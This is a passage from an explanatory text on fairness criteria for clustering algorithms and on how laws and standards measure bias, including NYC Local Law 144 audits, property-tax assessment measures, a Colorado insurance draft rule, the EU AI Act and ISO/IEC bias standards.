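Here $|C|$ is the size of the cluster and $|C\cap a|$ is the number of its members from group a. If half the population is red, the bounds could be 40% and 60%. *Fair Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) describes a version with only an upper bound. With two groups, a cap of 60% on each also guarantees each at least 40%, but with three groups under the same cap, a cluster could be half group a and half group b, with no members from group c.

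In the simplest case, where the red and blue groups are equal in size, Chierichetti and colleagues' method for producing balanced clusters pairs each red point with a nearby blue one. It then runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on these pairs, called "fairlets". Each cluster is made of whole pairs, so it has as many red points as blue ones. But a point may end up in a cluster whose centre isn't the nearest, because it has to stay with its partner.

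More groups make the problem harder. In *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups*, Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) study how to repair an existing clustering, with as few changes as possible, so that every cluster has the population's proportions. A fast algorithm finds the best repair for two groups of equal size. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for more than two groups, even if all are the same size, so a fast exact algorithm is unlikely to exist.

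### Two red points and two blue points

Suppose there are two red points at 0 and two blue points at 10, and the user asks for two clusters. Ordinary k-means puts one centre at 0 and the other at 10. Every point is at its centre, so the total squared distance is zero, but each cluster has only one colour, so the balance is also zero. To get a balance of 1, each cluster needs one red point and one blue point. The best centre for such a pair is at 5, which gives every point a squared distance of 25 and a total of 100.

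Whether the balanced solution is better depends on what the clusters are for. Suppose the points are job seekers, and a website will show adverts for well-paid jobs to one cluster and for badly paid jobs to the other. With the ordinary clusters, only one group would see the well-paid jobs, while with the balanced ones, half of each group would. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* justifies proportional clusters on the grounds that any outcome that depends only on the cluster then affects the groups proportionally. This holds whichever cluster sees the well-paid jobs, so the website can impose balance before anyone decides which one will.

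The guarantee no longer holds if something other than the cluster affects who sees an advert, for example if advertisers bid more to reach men. Members of balanced clusters are also less alike, so the adverts will suit them less well.

Now suppose that the positions are kilometres along a road and the clusters determine where to build two clinics. The ordinary solution places the clinics so that every patient is next to one. The balanced solution puts both at kilometre 5, so everyone travels 5 km, which benefits nobody unless the mix of patients in a waiting room matters. Balance is the wrong criterion here because the possible harm is having to travel far.

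A balanced solution can also put the whole burden on one group. Suppose two red patients live at kilometre 0 and two blue patients live at kilometre 10. Each clinic has to be where a patient lives, and each serves one red and one blue patient. If both clinics are at kilometre 0, the red patients don't travel at all and the blue patients travel 10 km each. If there is a clinic at each end, one patient from each group travels 10 km, so both groups average 5 km. The balance is 1 and the total distance is 20 km in both cases. Dickerson and colleagues construct a larger example of the same problem. They note that researchers usually report how much a fairness constraint increases the overall clustering objective, but almost never report the increase for each group.

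Balancing clusters can also mislead analysts. They often treat points far from their centre as anomalies, and a bank might investigate such accounts for fraud. Dickerson and colleagues describe a dataset in which every point is very close to its centre under ordinary clustering. Balancing the clusters assigns some of the blue points to a distant centre, and an analyst would probably flag them as anomalies. The bank could avoid this by using an ordinary clustering to look for anomalies and a balanced one for other purposes.

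### Criteria based on distance

If distance is the harm, it makes sense to compare distances across groups. Ghadiri and colleagues define the socially fair version of k-means as the clustering that minimizes the average cost of the worst-off group:

$$\min\ \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i\in a} d(x_i,c_i)^2,$$

where $n_a$ is the size of group a. This is the clustering counterpart of bounded group loss in regression with the cap set as low as possible. It protects whichever group is, on average, farthest from its centres.

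Suppose a town can afford one clinic. Ninety members of group a live at kilometre 0 and ten members of group b live at kilometre 10. k-means puts the clinic at kilometre 1, where the average squared distance is 1 for group a and 81 for group b. The socially fair solution puts it at kilometre 5, where the average is 25 for both groups. The total squared distance rises from 900 to 2,500 because the larger group now has to travel farther. Balance is the same at both locations, since the single cluster always has the population's proportions.

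The socially fair algorithm, Fair-Lloyd, changes only step 3 of Lloyd's algorithm. It moves the centres to minimize the larger of the two groups' average costs. The best centre for a cluster is always on the line between the average positions of its red members and its blue members, so the search is fast. The algorithm usually equalizes the two groups' costs, but a widely scattered group may have a higher cost wherever the centres are.

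On the Adult census data, Ghadiri and colleagues found that under ordinary k-means, women's average squared distance from their cluster centers was up to 15% higher than men's. For Asian and Pacific Islander people, the average was up to four times that for white people. *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* (2021) reports that cluster-balancing algorithms can also leave some groups farther from their centers than others.

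These gaps are harder to interpret for census data than for clinics. A higher clustering cost means that a group's members resemble the typical member of their cluster less closely, which matters if someone chooses services to suit that typical member. The size of the gap also depends on the units, because measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars gives it far more weight relative to age. *A review of clustering models in educational data science towards fairness-aware learning* (2023) adds that the criterion applies only to methods that use centres.

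Proportional fairness also uses distance, but doesn't refer to a sensitive attribute. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2019) starts from the idea that if $n$ people share $k$ centres, any set of at least $n/k$ people is big enough to deserve one. A choice of centres $X$ is fair if no such set could find a location that all its members would prefer. More precisely, for every set $S$ of at least $\lceil n/k\rceil$ people and every possible centre $c$, somebody $i$ in $S$ must satisfy

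$$d(i,c)\ \ge\ d(i,X),$$

where $d(i,X)$ is the distance from $i$ to the nearest chosen centre. In the four-point example, any two people are entitled to a centre. The balanced solution with both centres at 5 is unfair, because the two red points would both prefer one at 0.

This protects sets of people that nobody named in advance, such as the residents of a remote village. But it gives no protection to a minority of fewer than $n/k$ people, and little to a larger one whose members live too far apart to agree on a location. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* counts the size requirement as an advantage, because it prevents a few unusual points from determining where a centre goes, but the requirement can also make the clustering much worse.

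Suppose 14 patients share three clinics. Six live at kilometre 0, six at kilometre 1, one about 1,000 km to the east and one about 1,000 km to the west. Any five people are entitled to a clinic, so kilometre 0 and kilometre 1 must each have one. That leaves one clinic for the two remote patients, and at least one of them will be about 1,000 km from the nearest clinic. k-means would put one clinic halfway between the two groups of six and one next to each remote patient, so nobody would travel more than half a kilometre. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* shows that for some datasets, every proportional solution has a k-means, k-median or k-center objective arbitrarily many times larger than the minimum.

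*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) objects that the definition isn't proportional enough. If $n/k$ people deserve one centre, ten times as many should deserve ten. Suppose 1,000 of 1,100 people live at the same spot and there are 11 centres. One centre at that spot puts all 1,000 at distance zero, so none of them can object if the other ten centres go to the remaining 100 people. That may be reasonable if the centres are clinics and one can treat 1,000 patients, but it is much less reasonable if they are delegates to an assembly.

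### Quotas for centres

When centres represent the other points, it can matter which groups they come from. A website might cluster 1,000 photographs of surgeons and show only the ten at the centres. *Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization* (2019) therefore fixes the number of centres from each group. The general version sets a lower and an upper limit:

$$L_a\ \le\ \text{number of centres from group } a\ \le\ U_a.$$

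*Fair Clustering for Data Summarization* (2024) uses only the lower limit. These quotas protect groups that might otherwise be missing from the summary. They make sense only if the centres are members of the dataset, which the averages in k-means usually aren't.

Quotas apply only to the centres, so they don't constrain who is in each cluster. The ordinary solution to the four-point example has one red centre and one blue centre, so it would meet a quota of one each even though its clusters are completely segregated.

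If groups overlap, so that a person can count both as a woman and as someone over 60, no fast algorithm can guarantee a clustering within any fixed factor of the optimum, assuming the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP. The algorithm in *Fair Clustering for Data Summarization* provides such a guarantee, but its running time grows exponentially, though only with the number of groups and centres.

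### Criteria that conflict and criteria that combine

Here is how the two solutions to the four-point example do on each criterion:

| Criterion | Centres at 0 and 10, one colour per cluster | Both centres at 5, mixed clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Fails: 0 | Meets it: 1 |
| Lowest worst-group cost | Meets it: 0 | Fails: 25 |
| One centre from each group | Meets it | Not applicable, as nobody is at 5 |
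| Proportional fairness | Meets it | Fails |

Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues proved in *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* (2023) that such conflicts can't always be avoided. They call two criteria incompatible if, for some datasets, no clustering meets both. Bounds on group shares are incompatible with social fairness for two or more clusters and with proportional fairness for five or more. Quotas for centres are incompatible with both social and proportional fairness for three or more clusters. To treat social fairness as a condition, they require the worst group's cost to stay within some multiple of the lowest achievable. In the four-point example, no multiple is large enough, because the lowest worst-group cost is zero and every balanced solution has a positive cost.

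These results are weaker than those for yes-or-no decisions, where independence and separation conflict in every dataset with unequal base rates unless the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes. In clustering, the proofs show only that the criteria conflict in some datasets. If red and blue points are distributed similarly, an ordinary clustering may already be nearly balanced and have similar costs for both groups.

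Balance and quotas for centres combine well, but the order matters. Suppose a k-center solution has balanced clusters and nobody is more than 5 km from their centre. If it has too few blue centres, the algorithm can make some blue members into centres and divide their clusters between the new and old centres. Any two members of a cluster are at most 10 km apart, so the largest distance can at most double, but each group's count in a cluster may be up to two people outside its bounds. Meeting the quotas first and then balancing the clusters is riskier. The ordinary four-point solution meets the quotas with a largest distance of zero, but balancing its clusters raises that distance to 10 if the centres have to be existing points.

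Dickerson and colleagues tested this on 20,000 people from the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. An algorithm that only met the quotas produced clusters almost as tight as an ordinary algorithm's, but they could violate the bounds on group shares more than five times as badly. Two algorithms designed for both criteria met the quotas exactly and came close to meeting the bounds, and their clusters were about as tight as those from an algorithm for the bounds alone.

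In *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means*, Funk, Hennes and colleagues (2026) argue that many applications need both balanced clusters and quotas on the centres. If a company divides its staff into mixed teams but all the team leaders come from one group, the leaders may act in their own interest. If the leaders are diverse but the teams aren't, the members may put pressure on the leaders. The method separately computes a set of centres that meets the quotas and a balanced assignment that can split people between clusters. It then redirects people to the chosen centres and rounds the fractions so that each person belongs to one cluster.

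For k-center, this method guarantees that the largest distance is at most four times the best possible, down from eight previously. The guaranteed factor is about 10 for k-median and about 325 for k-means. Because k-means squares distances, a factor of 325 would allow typical distances about 18 times the best possible. These are worst-case limits, and actual results are usually much closer to the best possible.

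All three guarantees allow each group's count to be off by up to two people. This hardly matters in a cluster of 500, but it can make the criterion meaningless in a cluster of four. If each group must make up exactly half of the cluster, four people from one group and none from the other would still pass, because each count is within two of the required two.

### Judging a clustering by its effect on welfare

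People can care about both distance and who else is in their cluster. Dickerson and colleagues therefore suggest scoring how well off a clustering makes each person, then choosing the clustering that is best for the worst-off group. They prove that this can do better than both balance and social fairness, using an example with two regions of equal population. Mixing the groups means journeys of at least 7 km in the first region, where they live far apart, but at most 2 km in the second. Each person's score is 3 minus their distance in kilometres, plus 3 times the balance of their cluster.

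| Clustering | Average points, first region | Average points, second region | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced in both regions | At most −1 | At most 5 | At most 2 |
| Socially fair, with no mixing | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| Mixed only in the second region | 2 | At least 4 | At least 3 |

The figures are the same for both groups, so both prefer the third clustering. But this result depends on the points assigned. If a fully mixed cluster were worth 7 points instead of 3, people in the first region would get 3 points from mixing at a distance of 7 km and only 2 from staying apart. Someone has to decide how many kilometres a mixed school is worth, since the clustering data don't determine this.

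*Welfare-Centric Clustering* turns the idea into algorithms. It defines the average disutility of group $a$, meaning how badly off the group is, as

$$D_a=\frac{1}{n_a}\left(\lambda\sum_{i\in a} d(x_i,c_i)^2+(1-\lambda)\sum_{j}|C_j|\,\nu_{a,j}\right).$$

The first sum is the group's clustering cost. In the second, $\nu_{a,j}$ is how far the group's share of cluster $j$ lies outside an allowed range around its share of the population, and larger clusters count for more. The weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. One algorithm aims to minimize the disutility of the worst-off group, and the other aims to minimize the sum of disutilities over all groups. With $\lambda=1$, the first objective is social fairness.

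In experiments on standard datasets, with between 4 and 15 clusters and $\lambda=0.5$, the first algorithm left the worst-off group with a lower disutility than did k-means, a socially fair algorithm, or a method that limits the clustering cost and then makes the clusters as proportional as it can. The second algorithm did about as well as the version of the cost-limiting method designed for sums. Each algorithm was scored on the formula it was built to minimize, so the results are better evidence of how well the algorithms minimize those formulas than of whether people would be better off.

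The formula can rank the same solutions differently depending on the units. In the four-point example, suppose that the allowed range is zero and $\lambda=0.5$. If the positions are in kilometres, the ordinary solution gives each group a disutility of 0.5 and the balanced one gives 12.5, so the ordinary one is better. If the same positions are in units of 10 km, the squared distances shrink from 25 to 0.25. The balanced solution then gives a disutility of 0.125 and becomes the better one. A designer therefore has to choose $\lambda$ and the units together.

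The original proposal considered what being placed in each cluster leads to, but the formula also omits this. The formula penalizes under-representation of a group in any cluster, even one whose members get only adverts for badly paid work. By default it penalizes over-representation too, though a designer can switch that off.

### Stability and quality for each group

Two more recent proposals concern harms that the earlier criteria miss. *UniFair* (Karra, Papanikou and colleagues, 2026) considers how easily someone could end up in a different cluster. Suppose the centres are at 0 and 10, so the boundary between the clusters is at 5. Everyone in group a is at −2 and everyone in group b is at 2. Both groups are 2 away from their centre, so they have the same cost. But a measurement error of 4 could move a member of group b into the other cluster, while a member of group a is 7 from the boundary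 and would not move.

Karra and colleagues measure each point's squared distance to the boundary between its two nearest centres, average it within each group, and try to make the lowest group average as high as possible. They call this "separation fairness", but it has nothing to do with the separation criterion for predictions. Their full method adds the worst group's clustering cost:

$$\text{average cost}+\lambda_{\text{soc}}\cdot\text{highest group cost}-\lambda_{\text{sep}}\cdot\text{lowest group boundary distance}.$$

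The method minimizes this total, and the two weights set the importance of each kind of fairness. Karra and colleagues tested it on four datasets about people, using sex or marital status as the sensitive attribute and repeating each test with ten random starts. Raising the weight on boundary distance moved the worst-off group farther from the boundaries, but it slightly increased the overall clustering cost and sometimes the cost for the worst-off group. Raising the other weight had roughly the opposite effect, so the two kinds of unfairness seem largely distinct.

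They also compared UniFair with a method that makes clusters independent of the group, using images of handwritten digits from two collections, with the collection as the sensitive attribute. Under the independence-based method, one collection's average cost was more than twice the other's (0.59 and 0.26), while under UniFair the costs were nearly equal (0.07 and 0.06). The two methods measure distance on different scales, so costs are comparable only within each method. The comparison confirms that independence doesn't ensure equal cost, although the groups here were image collections rather than people.

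Some individuals can be right next to the boundary even when the average distance from it is high. Being near a boundary is bad only if the person would be worse off on the other side.

Le Quy, Le Thanh and colleagues (2025), in *FACROC*, count more than 20 fairness notions for clustering and add another, which compares how well the algorithm clusters each group, judged by whether similar points tend to share a cluster. For each group, a curve shows how well similarity alone identifies the pairs of points that share a cluster. The area under the curve is the chance that a random pair from the same cluster is more similar than a random pair from different clusters. FACROC is the area between the two groups' curves. It ranges from 0 to 1, and 0 means equal quality.

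They compared k-means, another ordinary method and three fair ones on six datasets. The table shows the results for k-means and the fairlet method. The last column gives the balance of the whole dataset, which is the highest balance any clustering of it can reach.

| Data | FACROC, k-means | FACROC, fairlets | Balance, k-means | Balance, fairlets | Highest possible balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
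| Adult | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.168 | 0.500 | 0.481 |
| COMPAS | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.419 | 0.570 |
| Credit card clients | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.615 | 0.696 | 0.656 |
| German credit | 0.012 | 0.088 | 0.301 | 0.455 | 0.449 |
| Students, mathematics | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.423 | 0.899 |
| Students, Portuguese | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.388 | 0.418 | 0.695 |

k-means had the best FACROC score of the five methods on five datasets, counting one tie, and the worst balance on five. An organisation could therefore call k-means the fairest method or the least fair, depending on the measure it reports.

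K-means scores well on FACROC partly because it clusters well. If the areas under both groups' curves are at least 0.97, the area between the curves can't be more than 0.06, however the algorithm treats the groups. On the Adult data, k-means split people almost perfectly into two clusters, so both curves were perfect and FACROC was zero. Yet one cluster had about six members of one sex for every member of the other. A method that clustered both groups equally badly could also score zero.

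Some of the other figures need caution. On three datasets, the balance reported for fairlets is higher than is possible for the whole dataset, so that method may have run on only a sample of the people. Le Quy and colleagues also seem to treat higher scores for proportional fairness as better, although lower scores should be better under their definition. If lower is better, k-means beat the algorithm designed for proportional fairness on all six datasets.

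Setzu and Guidotti conclude that "no single fairness measure is universally optimal for clustering". The experiments so far can do little to narrow the choice. Dickerson and colleagues complain that most researchers use a few public datasets without asking whether clustering suits the data, and that different papers apply different clustering methods to the same data. The Adult data, for example, record people's age, work and education, but nobody used clusters to decide which adverts to send those people or where to build clinics for them, so the data can't show which criterion would have served them best.

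## What laws and technical standards require

A regulator who wants companies to test their systems has to name a fairness measure or let someone else choose one. New York City named one for hiring tools, including those that sort people into several classes or give them scores. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to look for bias but names no measure. Property-tax assessors go further by setting numerical limits on how large a gap can be.

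### New York City's rule for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. In 2023 the city added the required calculations, which the law itself doesn't specify, to the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York.

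If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are the two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of these. If a tool sorts people into classes, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for every class, so four styles produce 92 impact ratios. Checking each class against the rest is a complete test of independence, and it shows where each gap is.

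Impact ratios don't show which gaps matter. Suppose a tool labels 30% of men and 20% of women "directive", and 10% of men and 20% of women "supportive". The women's impact ratio is 0.67 for the first style and the men's is 0.5 for the second. Whether either group is worse off depends on which style the employer wants. Ratios also exaggerate gaps in rare classes. If 2% of one group and 1% of another are assigned to a class, the ratio is 0.5, although the ratio for not being assigned to it is 0.99.

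If a tool gives scores, the auditor takes three steps:

1. Find the median score $m$ of all candidates together.
2. Calculate each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above $m$.
3. Divide each group's scoring rate by the highest scoring rate of any group.

In symbols, with $S$ for the score, group a's impact ratio is

$$\frac{P(S>m\mid A=a)}{\max_g P(S>m\mid A=g)}.$$

The rule illustrates this with a tool that scores 168 candidates for "culture fit":

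| Groups compared | Highest scoring rate | Lowest scoring rate | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men, 54.3% | Women, 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Race or ethnicity | Hispanic or Latino, 64.2% | White, 37.5% | 0.58 |
| Both combined | Hispanic men and Pacific Islander men, 75% | Asian women, 25% | 0.33 |

The tool meets the four-fifths rule when people are grouped by sex alone, but falls far short when they are grouped by both sex and ethnicity. However, the last row compares only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median, with four Pacific Islander men, three of whom did. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, his group's rate would have been 100%, and the Asian women's ratio would have dropped from 0.33 to 0.25 without any change in their scores.

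The rule lets an auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and rate. In the rule's other example, a résumé-screening tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. They are 17 of about 2,570 applicants, so an auditor could omit the one ratio that looks bad. Including it isn't very informative either, because the ratio would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them.

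Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to remove the 2% exemption because it can hide the groups most exposed to bias. By their census figures, even men and women of two or more races each make up less than 2% of New Yorkers. Removing the exemption would produce more ratios like the 0.789, so the city would also need to require margins of error. (Both work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits.)

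### From averages to the median

An earlier draft of the rule, which the city withdrew after publishing it for comment, divided each group's average score by the highest group average. One serious problem with a ratio of averages is that it depends on where the scale starts. If women average 40 points and men 60, the ratio is 0.67. Adding 100 points to everyone's score raises it to 0.875, although the candidates' ranking hasn't changed. The median version doesn't have this problem, because changing the scores without changing their order leaves the same people above the median.

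Ratios of averages also tend to make disparities look smaller. In the recruitment data that Filippi and colleagues studied, one model gave black candidates an average score 0.84 times that of the highest-scoring group, but their pass rate at the company's cut-off was 0.70 times that group's.

The median has weaknesses of its own. As the example of two groups with equal averages showed, groups can tie at the median and still have very different chances at a higher cut-off. Tied scores cause trouble too. Suppose a tool awards one to five stars, and two groups of equal size get these results:

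| | Four or five stars | Three stars | One or two stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Group b | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The median is three stars. Counting people above the median gives group b an impact ratio of 0.67. The formula in Filippi and colleagues' paper counts people at or above the median, which puts group b ahead, 70% to 60%.

The rule has no separate calculation for tools that rank candidates. An auditor could treat each candidate's position as a score, but the calculation would then compare only how many members of each group are in the top half of the list. That is of little use if employers read only the first 20 of 1,000 names.

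Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.33, below the four-fifths (0.8) benchmark common in US employment testing, and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a rejected candidate might use the published figure in a lawsuit.

### How often the median misleads

In the data that Filippi and colleagues studied, the median and the company's real cut-off gave different verdicts under the four-fifths rule in four of 20 cases. These are the groups concerned, with the researchers' two alternative measures in the last two columns:

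| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off | Average ratio over all selection rates | Share of selection rates with a ratio of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.83 | 50% |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.83 | 65% |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.84 | 66% |

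Of the four disagreements, model 1's is the least serious, because its two ratios are nearly the same and fall on either side of 0.8. For the other three models, the ratios differ by about 0.1, which is enough to change an employer's view of the tool. All the data come from one company, so the study shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

To define these measures, let $B_a(p)$ be group a's impact ratio if the employer rejects a share $p$ of all candidates. The average ratio and the share of selection rates are then

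$$\int_0^1 B_a(p)\,w(p)\,dp \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[B_a(p)\ge 0.8]\,w(p)\,dp.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The weight $w(p)$ represents how likely each rejection rate is, and Filippi and colleagues weight all rates equally. Suppose a group's ratio is 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.5 when an employer selects 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of candidates, respectively. At the median the ratio is 0.85, which is above 0.8. The average of the five ratios is 0.8, and three of the five (60%) are at least 0.8. If the employer never selects more than 30% of candidates, only the last two ratios are relevant, so the average falls to 0.6 and the share that are at least 0.8 falls to zero.

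Filippi and colleagues suggest 0.8 as a provisional limit for both measures. With that limit, models 3 and 5 pass on the average, although both violated the four-fifths rule at the company's cut-off. All four models fail on the share of selection rates, including model 2, which met the rule at that cut-off. Neither measure can therefore replace a test at the cut-off actually used.

The researchers worked at Holistic AI, which sells audits and stood to gain from more demanding rules. But anyone can check their main objection with two made-up groups, without having to trust the researchers.

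### What the rule leaves to the auditor

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several gaps in the rules for auditing hiring tools. The rules require an audit to use enough historical data to be "statistically significant" but don't define the term. If an employer has too little data, the auditor may use test data, such as made-up applications, but the results can depend on how that data is created. It is also unclear whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process around it.

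Because of the vagueness about significance, the outcome can depend on what the auditor presumes. In the culture-fit example, chance alone would produce a gap between men and women at least as large as the observed one about a fifth of the time, so an auditor who presumes that the tool is fair would find no violation. An auditor who wanted proof that the impact ratio is at least 0.8 would fail the same tool, because with so few candidates the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.1. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in a trial.

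The rules also forbid auditors from inferring a candidate's sex or ethnicity, so people who don't state these are left out of the calculations. The two examples in the rule exclude 250 and 15 people for this reason. Guessing from names would introduce errors, but if one group is less willing to answer, the people counted may not be representative of all applicants.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that the rules don't limit where the data come from or how old they are, and some published audits seem to use data from outside New York. They recommend that the regulator fully re-examine a small random sample of tools, because auditors currently rely on data that the audited company supplies.

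### Compliance and enforcement

Many employers may not carry out the audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks.

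The state's reviewers looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit. Employers who stay silent are therefore hard to catch, and they avoid the complaints that publishing a low ratio invites. For a large company, fines of up to $1,500 per violation may not outweigh that advantage.

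Enforcement may be getting stricter. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement from the responsible city department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. The forecast covers the department's work in general, so it may not mean more inspections of hiring tools.

### Numerical limits for property taxes and insurance

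A property-tax assessor predicts what each home would sell for, and the owner pays tax based on that prediction. If the predictions are too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, the owners of cheap homes pay more than their share. Assessors test for this by comparing predictions with actual sale prices, and the test has something like a pass mark.

One measure, the price-related differential, divides the average ratio of assessment to price by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. For $n$ homes with assessments $v_i$ and sale prices $s_i$, it is

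$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i/s_i}{\sum_i v_i\,/\sum_i s_i}.$$

Suppose a home that sold for $100,000 was assessed at $110,000, and one that sold for $500,000 was assessed at $450,000. The ratios of assessment to price are 1.1 and 0.9, which average 1. The total assessment is $560,000 and the total price is $600,000, a ratio of 0.933. The differential is the average ratio divided by this overall ratio, 1/0.933, or about 1.07. The 2013 standard of the International Association of Assessing Officers, a professional body, accepts values from 0.98 to 1.03, so these assessments fail.

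A second measure in that standard, the coefficient of price-related bias, estimates how the assessment ratio changes each time a home's value doubles. A coefficient of −0.05 means the ratio falls by about 5% per doubling, so a home worth eight times as much as another has a ratio about 15% lower. The standard recommends values between −0.05 and 0.05 and treats anything beyond ±0.10 as unacceptable.

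Agreement was easier here partly because sale prices provide a true outcome, at least for homes that sell. The direction of an error also has a clear meaning, because a higher assessment means a higher tax bill. The groups are price levels, so nobody has to record or guess an owner's ethnicity. Most importantly, few people dispute the goal, since a tax on property value is supposed to follow property value, but in hiring people disagree about whether groups should get proportional shares or equally qualified candidates should have equal chances.

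Sale prices are partly a matter of luck, which can push the differential above 1 even when assessments are fair. If an assessor values two identical homes at $100,000 each and they sell for $90,000 and $110,000, the differential is 1.01. The accepted band allows for this by extending further above 1 than below it. The measures also compare homes only by price, so an assessor could overvalue homes in black neighbourhoods, undervalue equally expensive homes in white ones, and still pass.

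A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through outside consumer data and algorithms. In a draft regulation from September 2023, the state's insurance regulator proposed that life insurers test for ethnic differences in premiums. Insurers would estimate customers' ethnicity from their names and addresses, then compare premiums per $1,000 of cover, allowing for factors such as age, sex and tobacco use. If a group paid at least 5% more than white customers and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would have to investigate which variables caused it. For example, if white customers paid $2 per $1,000 of cover, an average of $2.12 for another group could trigger an investigation, but $2.08 would not.

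This is a form of independence among customers who are alike in the listed factors. Every customer prefers a lower premium, so the sign of a gap is easy to interpret. The regulator also had to decide only that a 5% gap is worth investigating, not that it is unfair, and people with different views of fairness can accept that more easily. But a single regulator's draft is much weaker evidence of agreement than a profession's standard.

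The proposed test could also conflict with accurate pricing. If a group has higher death rates for reasons that the listed factors don't capture, premiums that match its risk will show a gap. Errors in estimating ethnicity also put some people in the wrong group, which usually makes real gaps look smaller. Colorado's draft allows these estimates despite the errors in order to get usable data, while New York's rule excludes people whose group is unknown.

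### The AI Act requires a search for bias but names no measure

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce such biases. Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination*, a guide for Europe's equality bodies, points out that the Act doesn't define bias, and it doesn't define accuracy either.

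The EU AI Act has no separate duty to be fair. The European Parliament proposed a fairness principle, but the final text omits it, as Davis and Schwemer explain in an abstract in the Legal Theory Blog post *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026). They expect fairness to gain practical meaning mainly through technical standards or related duties such as non-discrimination.

The most important standards are the "harmonised" ones, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to use them, but systems that follow them are presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Mittelstadt expects them to describe ways of measuring bias but leave providers to decide, in their own risk assessments, which gaps are acceptable. Equality bodies can ask to see the resulting documents and, if these aren't enough, request further tests.

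### What the international documents say about measures

CEN and CENELEC have two international documents to build on. ISO/IEC (2021) published a technical report on bias in AI, TR 24027, which defines four criteria: equalized odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and "predictive equality", meaning equal false positive rates. It has no separate definition for any version of sufficiency. How much help it offers depends on the kind of output:

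| Output | Help in TR 24027's chapter on measuring fairness |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Formulas for all four criteria |
| Several classes | The formulas for equalized odds and demographic parity still apply, but the other two need one favourable class |
| A number | A reference to two research papers |
| A ranking or clusters | None |

One of the two papers is *Fair Regression*, by Agarwal and colleagues, which proposes both independence and a cap on each group's average error. An auditor who follows the reference must therefore still choose between two very different criteria. The user must also set the allowed gap, which the report calls "delta". CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) is the European edition of the same report.

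The second document, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, covers numerical predictions by name. For "appropriate metrics", however, its final draft refers back to TR 24027, and so for regression to the same two papers. It is more demanding about procedure. An organisation has to:

1. Set its tolerances before it evaluates the system, and justify them in writing.
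2. State any criteria for the system's outputs as numbers, such as a maximum false positive rate.
3. Test whether the outputs are equally correct for different groups, and document why it chose its measures.
4. Explain any differences between groups to the people concerned.

Setting tolerances in advance stops a company from choosing a limit to fit its results, but it doesn't stop the company from choosing a generous limit at the start. The focus on correct outputs favours error-based criteria. A tool that perfectly predicts market salaries would be equally accurate for men and women even if the market underpaid women.

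The specification doesn't cover ranking, but it warns in an example that always sorting by score can magnify small biases, as happened when small differences in relevance among the six job applicants led to large differences in exposure. The specification also recommends using several measures, partly to make results harder to manipulate. CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) brought the specification into the European system in November 2024, but neither document is a harmonised standard.

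### The draft European standard on bias

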